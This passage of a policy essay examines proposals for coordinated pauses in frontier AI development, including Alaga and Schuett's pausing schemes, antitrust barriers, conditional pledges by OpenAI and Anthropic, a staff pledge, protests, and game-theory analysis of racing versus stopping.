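Suppose Corvid Labs, the invented company from earlier, joins the scheme with three invented rivals, Dunlin, Egret and Fulmar, whose models are about as capable as its own. An outside auditor tests Corvid's newest model partway through training. In 6 of 20 attempts, the model breaks into a simulated company network without help.

Someone has to decide whether 6 out of 20 counts as a failure. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because a pause is disruptive, but they also don't want a dangerous model to pass. They leave the exact threshold to later research. Suppose the auditor decides the result is a failure.

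Corvid halts the training run. It also has to halt "similar" models, and the obvious candidate is the model it already sells, which has the same design and a little less training. If that model counts as similar, Corvid must restrict the product that brings in most of its income. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity, but they don't choose among them or set a cut-off.

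The auditor then notifies the rivals. Dunlin's model is close to Corvid's by every measure, so Dunlin stops. Egret's model is just as large, but Egret trained it mostly on chemistry, so whether it counts as similar depends on whether the comparison uses size or training data. Fulmar disputes the result. It argues that the simulated network had a flaw that no real company would leave open, and that its own model couldn't do the same task. Fulmar may be right, but it has a product launch next month and would probably make this argument even if it were wrong.

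During the investigation, Corvid cuts the model off from the internet, looks for the source of the ability and trains the model to refuse such requests. The auditor repairs the test network and reruns the original model, which now succeeds 4 times out of 20, but this doesn't settle the argument. Fulmar can't examine Corvid's model for itself either. Alaga and Schuett think confidentiality and antitrust worries make it unrealistic for rivals to join such an investigation.

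Two months later, Dunlin wants to resume development. Alaga and Schuett expect this to happen, since the other developers will usually be ready before the one whose model failed. They suggest making the test for resuming harder than the test that triggered the pause, and they accept that whoever makes the decision will need discretion. If each company decides for itself, Dunlin resumes while Corvid is still repairing its model, and Corvid learns that being the first to find a danger puts it at a disadvantage.

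Even if everyone made these judgements well, the scheme would not meet the risk-limit version of an absolute standard, because it lets developers keep building until a test reveals a serious problem. A model could pass every test anyone has thought of and still pose a risk far above Russell's limit.

### Four ways to run it

How Fulmar's dispute ends depends on which version of the scheme the companies have adopted. Alaga and Schuett describe four.

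Under voluntary pausing, Fulmar carries on. Developers promise nothing, but outsiders expect them to publish their test results before releasing a model, and public criticism may push them to stop. This is close to what companies already do, needs no contract or law, and can adapt quickly if a danger turns out to be smaller or larger than expected. But it is unreliable, because developers can choose tests their models will pass, and money or national interest may outweigh public criticism. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions and see this one as a stopgap.

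Under a pausing agreement, the companies sign a contract that requires each of them to hire an outside tester, tell the others about a failure, and pause until the group agrees that the models have met the safety thresholds. Fulmar would take its complaint to an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, and would owe a penalty if it lost and kept training. In a variation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would make pausing a condition of membership. The advantage is that the promise is binding, but Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign it, and dislike leaving a matter of public safety entirely in private hands.

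With a mutual auditor, each company signs its own agreement with the same auditor instead of contracting with the other companies. The auditor tests all their models, tells the companies about any failure and decides when work may resume. Fulmar would have accepted the auditor's decision in advance. The tests would be consistent and less biased than a company's own, and an auditor with access to the models could check, to some extent, that work had really stopped. Alaga and Schuett think this version is close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what might actually happen. Its main weakness is that it gives a lot of power to one organization, whose subjective judgement could cost a developer billions of dollars. The testing is also risky because an auditor has to draw out dangerous behavior to measure it.

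In the last version, a law requires outside tests and a pause after a failure. A regulator alerts the other developers, supervises the investigation, fines companies that disobey and decides when the pause ends. This should produce the most compliance, and it is the only version that involves an elected government. But the law would take time to pass, and companies would lobby to weaken it. Legislators would also have to define terms like "dangerous capabilities" in words that still made sense several years later. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually face such a legal duty and use the private versions until then.

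### Would developers really stop?

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey did not cover who would enforce such a pause.

As with Anthropic's old policy, the cost of a pause gives developers a reason to use easy tests, or to train their models to pass without making them any safer. Alaga and Schuett propose keeping the test material private, hiding some of the methods and using long evaluations in which human testers keep changing their approach. That would make it harder to cheat on a particular test, but it wouldn't stop a developer from picking a lenient tester. Auditing can be profitable, so other firms will probably enter the business, and unless a law or an agreement names a single auditor, developers can shop around. Alaga and Schuett discuss using several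 auditors and note that it would be hard to agree on a common danger threshold, and that a developer that had fallen behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up.

A company might also submit one model for testing and release a different one. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 documentation that outside testers had examined a different version from the one it released. Auditors could compare digital fingerprints of the two models' weights, but they would have to keep doing so for as long as the model was on sale, because developers keep updating models after release.

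Enforcement is harder, because courts in many countries are reluctant to force a company to perform a contract and usually make it pay damages instead. If a pause would cost Fulmar $3 billion and the penalty is $1 billion, Fulmar saves $2 billion by breaking its word. Alaga and Schuett propose tying penalties to revenue, so that defying a pause would be ruinous, and asking cloud computing companies to cut off a developer that continues. The first idea is sensible if anyone will sign such a contract. The second wouldn't do much to stop a developer like Google, which owns its data centers. Alaga and Schuett concede that a costly pause would probably need legal authority behind it.

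A company that is ahead could also abuse the scheme. If Corvid leads, it could falsely report a failed test so that its rivals have to pause. Alaga and Schuett reply that many employees would have to cooperate in such a lie, and that whistleblower protections would make it risky. That seems right for outright fraud, but less so for a borderline result like 6 out of 20, which a company could honestly report either way.

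If researchers spend the pause improving their algorithms, capabilities could leap when training restarts. Alaga and Schuett say that the restrictions must therefore slow capabilities research as well as deployment. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts about whether to pause related research at all. The problem has grown since 2023, because a company's existing AI models can now do a good deal of that research.

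They also thought the objection that a US pause would let Chinese companies catch up was overblown. They expected pauses to be short and US export controls to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. They also thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared the Communist Party, but this argument has become less convincing since.

### Why a pause looks like a cartel

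Antitrust law could block the scheme before any of these problems arose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But a few kinds of agreement are so reliably harmful that courts treat them as illegal per se, without considering the justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

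In the June 2026 Lawfare article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that a coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw this as a restriction of output would find it illegal per se (Felstead, 2026). Similarly, if the only three bakeries in a town agree to bake a third less bread, they break the law even if they sincerely believe that the town eats too much of it.

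Developers could argue that the per se rule shouldn't apply to a joint pause. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a longer paper behind the article, that courts sometimes decline to apply the rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, or where competitors must cooperate for the product to exist. The Supreme Court's example was college football, which would be impossible if the teams couldn't agree on the size of the field. An AI developer would struggle to show that a joint pause is necessary in this way, since companies can and do sell models without one.

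Even if the developers won that argument, a court would judge their joint pause under the rule of reason, and they might still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act assumes that competition is good, so a defendant can't easily argue that competition in its own industry is too dangerous. Felstead concedes that a court might treat AI developers more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. To rely on that possibility, a company's lawyers would still have to recommend years of litigation.

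Besides the federal government, state attorneys general can sue, and so can customers, who can recover three times their losses.

### The safest private version binds nobody

Felstead goes through Alaga and Schuett's versions and finds that the legal risk varies a great deal.

| Version | What holds a developer to it | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
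| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still stops the others' work |
| Legal duty | A regulator that can impose fines | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Among the private versions, only the one in which nobody has promised anything carries little legal risk. Felstead explains that better drafting won't fix this, because a pause needs commitments, notices, verification and consequences for cheating to work, and a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. In an essay published the same month, Anthropic had asked for several of them.

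Alaga and Schuett, who say they aren't antitrust experts, imagined that separate contracts with a mutual auditor would avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead thinks the arrangement could still function as a joint limit on output, because Dunlin has promised to stop if Corvid fails a test. An independent auditor using objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. But as the example showed, the tests leave a lot to the auditor's discretion, and every subjective decision about which models are "similar" would weaken that argument.

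OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. In Felstead's reading, a promise to stop competing could be purely unilateral and therefore lawful. But assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent, so there may then be an agreement.

The legal duty avoids the dilemma because it is both the most binding version and the safest under antitrust law, but it is the only version the companies can't create themselves.

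### Possible repairs

Felstead considers several ways for Congress or the antitrust agencies to make room for a private pause.

One option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and lets participants limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. As it stands, it would probably protect joint safety testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent, temporary and reviewable process.

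Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for AI that would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". Felstead likes the idea, but the draft's wording seems to suit the notice in the third step better than the pause that follows it. Corvid could warn Dunlin without antitrust liability, but the two might still break the law by agreeing to pause.

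The agencies could act without Congress. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines had "safety zones" for arrangements that were very unlikely to do harm, such as joint research when at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. A pause that every frontier developer joined would leave no such rivals, so new guidelines would need a different kind of safe harbor. A developer could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed plan. According to ProMarket, the department quickly issued several of these letters during the COVID-19 pandemic to medical suppliers who wanted to cooperate. Those suppliers wanted to speed up production, however, while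 AI developers would be asking permission to pause development.

Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop a state or a customer from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer more protection, since it gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved for national defense. That would require a president who wants the pause. The government used Section 708 during the pandemic. Alaga and Schuett thought it promising, and Felstead lists it as a subject for further work.

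### What officials have done since

In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into new antitrust collaboration guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for guidance specifically on AI safety collaboration. The International Center for Law & Economics cited Felstead's (2026) Lawfare article from March, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Felstead had suggested there that antitrust fears might be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in their joint exercise of 2025. He had some hope for the agencies because Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. The comment period closed in May, and according to Williams Mullen's *New antitrust collaboration guidelines comment deadline approaches*, the agencies would then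 draft the new guidelines.

In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between AI companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. Law360's headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that the administration's view then became even blunter. Law360 described the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the safety conversations Amodei had mentioned.

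Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one.

People who want much tighter control of AI companies were no keener on an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks that wouldn't need one. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a politically mixed group of antitrust experts. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One warned that industries have often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".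 Another thought the companies' incentives were so poor that the government should regulate AI development directly, which is roughly what Alaga and Schuett also concluded.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' approving replies as acceptance. It also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they probably don't need to after the engineers' case.

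The plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement. Courts have held that competitors don't violate Section 1 just by watching each other and acting alike, and a few friendly public replies are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract with an auditor. Confirmation from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks probably helps the plaintiffs more. Alaga and Schuett had advised developers to make independent commitments and avoid discussing them with each other, but this complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, which shows how little it takes to get sued.

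The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption.

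## Pledges to stop if rival developers stop

Companies that can't safely sign a contract to pause together can instead each announce that they would stop if the others did. OpenAI and Anthropic have published promises of roughly this kind. In 2025, two men went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get such a pledge from the company, and in May 2026 a forum post proposed one for AI researchers.

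### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The company worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

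This is an odd sort of pause because the rival doesn't stop. OpenAI would end the race by joining the leader, and together they might well reach AGI sooner than the leader would have alone. Ending the race would help if the danger comes from haste, but it wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks that nobody should build AGI yet.

The promise is also easy to avoid. OpenAI decides whether a rival counts as value-aligned, and most companies can easily find fault with a competitor's values. The promise applies only if the rival comes close to AGI "before we do", and in a tight race every company can believe that it is level or slightly ahead.

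It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside is still in force. It formally stands, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out five principles for OpenAI, and stepping aside is not among them. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", which allows for a halt but doesn't promise one. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on the company's website on June 24, with the clause intact, and Altman's text neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws any of it. He also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", so if OpenAI has dropped the clause, it should explain why.

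### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic's June 2026 pledge is closer to a true mutual pause, since everyone would stop. But it applies only if rivals stop and systems exist that let developers check on each other and keep a bad actor from secretly getting ahead. Until someone builds those systems, Anthropic would not have to stop even if every rival announced a halt.

Favaro and Clark also thought that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to all stop under the same conditions. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), Amodei said in December that he supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the plan as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". That seems right because,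 as Favaro and Clark point out, a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing doesn't prove anything about the company's motives, but the valuation gives an idea of how much money Anthropic would risk if it had to honor its pledge.

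### A pledge for the staff

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes a pledge for lab employees rather than companies. Each signer would agree to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed. The post leaves N and K blank and suggests seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety work.

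The first step would be a survey of whether staff would sign any version of the pledge. If enough would, a website would collect real names, check where each signer worked, and keep the names secret until every lab reached the threshold N. Meanwhile, it would publish a running count for each lab under a label such as "Org. A", so signers could see a walkout coming and prepare.

The proposer was inspired by biologists who voluntarily gave up work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. AI researchers would have more to lose. They might be fired, and an employee on an H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff at Chinese labs could face worse. The proposer also admits that there is probably no way to verify a work email address without some risk that the employer will find out.

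The table sets the three texts against the six parts of a pledge.

| | OpenAI's Charter | Anthropic's June statement | Staff pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Competing with one project, which OpenAI then helps | Frontier development, which may only slow down | The signer's own work on making models more capable |
| Trigger | A safety-conscious rival gets close to AGI first | Verification systems exist, and others at the frontier verifiably slow or stop | N signatures at every listed lab |
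| Judge | None named | None named | Whoever runs the website counts the signatures |
| What lifts it | Nothing specified | Nothing specified, though the pause is "temporary" | K months pass |
| Way out | OpenAI can find the rival unsuitable | "We expect" is not a promise | Signers could probably revoke if their circumstances changed |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |

The staff pledge is the most precise, because anyone with the list of names could count signatures and months. But it gives signers a reason to break it, since they lose nothing by doing so and may lose their jobs if they keep it.

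It might not slow a lab much, either. If N were 100 and a lab had 1,000 researchers (invented numbers), the lab would still have 900 researchers and its AI models. One commenter on the proposal worried that progress might come to depend more on computing power than on researchers. The proposer thought the labs still needed their people but agreed that "the window for researchers to have a major impact may be closing".

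The proposer argues that the idea is useful even if it fails, because a poor response would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't regulate itself. But if the case for regulation grows stronger whether many people sign or few, the number of signatures provides little information. A low number could just mean that people were worried about their visas.

Many more employees will sign a statement that doesn't commit them to anything. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research but includes no promises about the signers' own work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so signing can't have been very risky for employees there. One signer,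 John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, did want labs to start designing the pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

A union might make a walkout safer. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's 1,200-person London office was about to vote on unionizing in December 2026. The organizers want staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds. They mostly have weapons and surveillance in mind, but the same protection could in principle cover someone who refuses to train a more capable model.

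### The hunger strike and the marches

On September 1, 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Four days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet soon joined him.

The two protests asked for different things. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives through AI development and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also demanded that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. These demands are close to the no-building version of the absolute standard and the duty to seek a halt, and they don't depend on what anyone else does.

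In an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Trazzi asked him to state publicly that the company would halt frontier development if "all the other major AI companies in the West and China" did the same (quoted in Waite, 2025, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*). Trazzi complained that many people had misread this as a demand to stop immediately. He had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis "might actually do" within a couple of weeks, as a first step toward a halt under an international agreement.

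It didn't happen within a couple of weeks. Trazzi reported that a close colleague had passed the letter to Hassabis, and some researchers came out to talk. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had told him to stop, but Sheremet planned to continue. Anthropic had not publicly responded to Reichstadter by the middle of the month. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which introduces his documentary, Trazzi says that some DeepMind employees supported the protest internally.

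The closest thing to an answer came in January 2026, when Hassabis said at Davos that he would be open to a conditional pause. The campaign group Stop The AI Race (2026) pointed out that this had been the main request of the DeepMind protest, and began asking other chief executives to say the same. It told them that OpenAI's Charter already promised to stop competing "if another lab is closer to AGI". This overstates the promise, because the Charter requires more than another lab being closer.

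Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that about 140 people were expected at a march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on March 21, and connected the march to Anthropic's decision the month before to drop its own commitment to pause. He expected about 200 people from 13 groups at another march on July 11, and described the demand as a pledge to stop if every other major AI company "(and China)" also stops. The novelist Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general, but was impressed by the "elegance" of this demand.

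A pledge to stop if rivals stop is elegant because it asks each company only for something it already claims to want. But some in the movement soon became dissatisfied with it. Stop The AI Race also partnered in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, planned for October 20, which used the slogan "Freeze AI Now!" and set no condition about rivals.

### When stopping pays

Suppose Corvid and Egret, two of the invented companies from earlier, are the only frontier developers. Each must decide whether to stop or race without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below show how much each company likes each outcome, considering profit, safety and everything else it cares about.

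| | Egret stops | Egret races |
|---|---|---|
| **Corvid stops** | 4 each | Corvid 1, Egret 3 |
| **Corvid races** | Corvid 3, Egret 1 | 2 each |

Both companies prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. But Corvid's worst outcome is stopping while Egret continues, so its choice depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to Egret stopping.

- Stopping is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 3p.
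- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p.

Stopping is the better choice when 1 + 3p is more than 2 + p, that is, when p is more than one half. If Corvid thinks there is a 60% chance that Egret will stop, it should stop too. At 40% it should race, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, it becomes the best result. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is 1 more than stopping, whatever Egret does. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had stopped. This second game is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' situation.

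Whether Axios is right depends on how much a company values winning alone. If its leaders think an unsafe race could kill everybody, including them, 3 may even be too high. If they expect the winner to dominate the world economy, 5 may be too low. Favaro and Clark wrote that the incentive to cheat on a pause is "enormous", because whoever continues "could inherit the lead". That is much closer to the second game. One company with that view is enough to start a race. If racing alone is worth 5 to Egret and 3 to Corvid, Egret will race, and Corvid will too if it realizes this.

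More rivals make the first game harder too. Suppose Corvid has four rivals, a pause works only if all of them stop, and they decide independently. Corvid needs the chance that all four stop to be above one half, so each must be more than about 84% likely to stop (0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5). If each is 70% likely to stop, the chance that all four do is only 24%.

Real companies don't decide independently, and a convincing public promise by one might make the others more willing to stop. But a company playing the second game would make the same promise, because it wants its rivals to stop whether or not it plans to stop itself, and it loses nothing by promising.

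### I will if you will

Suppose two companies, Corvid and Egret, each sincerely promise to stop if the other stops. They keep their promises if both stop, but also if both carry on, because then neither condition is met. A company breaks its promise only if the other stops and it doesn't follow.

When five companies each promise to stop developing AI if all the others do, there are 32 possible combinations of companies stopping and continuing. The promises rule out only the five combinations in which one company continues after the other four have stopped. For example, two companies could continue indefinitely after the other three had stopped, without any company breaking its promise.

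If there were only two companies, one could break the deadlock by stopping for a week to see whether the other kept its word. With five, one company stopping would not commit any other to stop, because each pledge applies only if *all* the others stop, and three would still be training models. So even if the protesters had got every statement they asked for, all the companies could have continued as before. Governments would still have learned from the statements that the companies were willing to stop if the others did, which may have been the most useful thing about them.

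Something like this deadlock appeared in September 2026, after industry leaders had endorsed a slower pace. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) describes a field in which everyone "wants the brake pulled" but nobody wants to go first.

### A threshold and a start date

The companies can escape the deadlock if each promise depends on the others signing rather than stopping. For example, the pledge could read, "If Corvid, Dunlin, Egret, Fulmar and Grebe have all signed by March 1, each of us will stop training new frontier models on April 1 for six months." Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its funding target.

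If Corvid signs the pledge in February and another developer doesn't, the pledge never takes effect and everyone keeps racing, as they would have anyway. If all the others sign too, Corvid gets the joint pause. Signing can't leave it worse off, as long as signers keep their promise. Even a company that would prefer to race while its rivals pause has a reason to sign, because if it refuses, its rivals won't pause either.

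The start date matters as much as the threshold. Without a start date, each signer could wait for the others to stop first, and the deadlock would return. The marchers' demand has no threshold or start date. The staff pledge has a threshold but no fixed date, though its public counts would give some warning.

Requiring every signature also gives every company a veto. The treaty banning all nuclear tests can't come into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and thirty years after it opened for signature, it still hasn't. A lower threshold is easier to reach. If each of the five companies is 90% likely to sign, independently of the rest, the chance of getting all five is 59% and the chance of getting at least four is 92%. But if four signatures are enough, one company can refuse to sign and keep developing AI while the other four stop.

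Other developers can also catch up. A commenter on the staff proposal used an index of AI capabilities to estimate that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. If so, a year-long pause by the leaders alone would mostly change who was in front. Amodei made a similar point about China in the essay quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). He thought the size of US companies' lead over authoritarian regimes limits how far democracies can slow down. A threshold pledge could cover newcomers by applying to any developer above a certain level of computing power, but a company that hasn't signed has no reason to obey it.

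A threshold doesn't help verify whether companies are working in secret, and the longer secret work goes undetected, the more tempting it is to cheat. Suppose the payoffs in the second game, where racing alone yields 5, arrive monthly during a six-month pause. An honest company gets 4 a month, or 24 in total. A company that cheats gets 5 a month until the others find out and start racing again, then 2 a month. Its total is 15 if they find out after one month and 24 if they find out after four, so it comes out ahead only if detection takes longer than four months. A short pause therefore needs very quick detection. This calculation assumes that a secret head start is worth nothing once the others resume, but if AI models can build better models, even one month's lead might be worth a lot.

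These problems don't make a joint pause hopeless. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticizes people in AI safety for greeting the enormous difficulties of technical alignment with enthusiasm but treating the difficulties of slowing down as reasons to give up. That criticism is fair, but someone still has to solve these problems, and a sincere promise doesn't solve them.

### What would make a promise believable

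Outsiders can't hold a company to a private assurance, which is why Trazzi asked Hassabis to make a public statement. But a company can change a public statement too. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI eventually removed the word "safely". Anthropic's scaling policy had been public for more than two years when the company removed the promise from it. A pledge would be harder to abandon if the company had to give, say, a year's notice before withdrawing it, because it couldn't then withdraw just as the pause was about to begin.

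The company also has to name the labs that must stop with it. The phrase "every other major lab in the world" lets the company argue that some lab in another country is major and hasn't stopped. Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" is vague in the same way, and the duties to delay in its scaling policy have a similar weakness. It would be much easier to check whether the seven labs in the staff proposal had stopped.

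A signing deadline forces companies to show whether they really want to pause. If signing closes on March 1 and Fulmar hasn't signed, everyone knows on March 2 which company to ask for an explanation. Without a deadline, a company can say for years that it is willing to pause and never have to commit.

A financial deposit is the strongest test of a pledge. In the second game, racing always yields 1 more than stopping. If each signer gives a trustee something worth more than 1, and loses it by training a frontier model during the pause, stopping becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. The deposit could be cash or the signer's own shares. The shares might rise sharply in value if the signer cheated and pulled ahead, which is a drawback, although the signer would also forfeit more of its gains.

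The deposit would have to be very large. A deposit of 1% would be $10 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, and an unchallenged lead in AI could easily be worth more than that. An independent party would also have to decide whether a signer had cheated, which requires the inspections that Anthropic wants but that don't yet exist.

A pledge with named partners, a start date and a forfeitable deposit would also bring back the antitrust risk of a signed contract. OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's statement carry much less legal risk for the companies, partly because neither puts money at stake.

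## What company leaders have said about pausing and regulation

Most of what company leaders say about slowing down commits them to even less than OpenAI's Charter or Anthropic's June statement does. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX all spoke in favor of a slower pace, but they mostly described what they would like to happen and only occasionally what their own companies would do. A four-step scale helps distinguish these statements. In the table, all of Corvid's rivals have verifiably stopped training, and Corvid hasn't.

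| Step | What Corvid's chief executive said beforehand | What follows when Corvid keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish | "It would be better if everyone stopped." | Nothing, since she may still think so |
| 2. Prediction | "If our rivals stopped, I expect we would too." | She guessed wrong |
| 3. Conditional promise | "If our rivals stop, we will stop." | Corvid has broken its word |
| 4. Binding obligation | "If our rivals stop, our license requires us to stop." | A regulator can punish Corvid |

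The scale ranks statements by how firmly their wording commits the speaker, not by how sincere they are or how much the speaker is offering, so a company can score well by committing to something small. Opinions about what governments or "the industry" ought to do count as wishes, however forcefully someone puts them. "We would stop" is harder to classify because it can be a prediction or a promise. Anthropic's June sentence is clearly a prediction because it begins with "we expect".

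### Wishes at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, in the week of January 23, 2026, Hassabis said that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace", so that society could get AI right. Amodei expressed the same wish, saying that it "would be better for the world". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described their message as "helplessness", because both men insisted that they couldn't slow down alone. Amodei thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which everyone slows down. The timing was also poor for seeking such an agreement from governments. At the same meeting, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the world was "in the midst of a rupture" and that its multilateral institutions were under threat.

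Hassabis went further in another appearance. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so." According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he added that he had always dreamed of the companies collaborating scientifically as AGI came near. He was predicting only that he would advocate for a pause, and Chang did not ask whether Google DeepMind would stop training.

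Even so, the answer impressed people. In Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, the journalist Robert Wright asked which of Amodei, Hassabis and Altman he would most trust with the planet's future. He tentatively chose Hassabis, largely because of what he had heard that week. The Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* also praised Hassabis but reported that Amodei had "rejected" slowing down, although Transformer had just quoted Amodei as preferring it. Both accounts can be right, because Amodei may want the industry to slow down and still refuse to slow his own company.

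### What Amodei asked for in June

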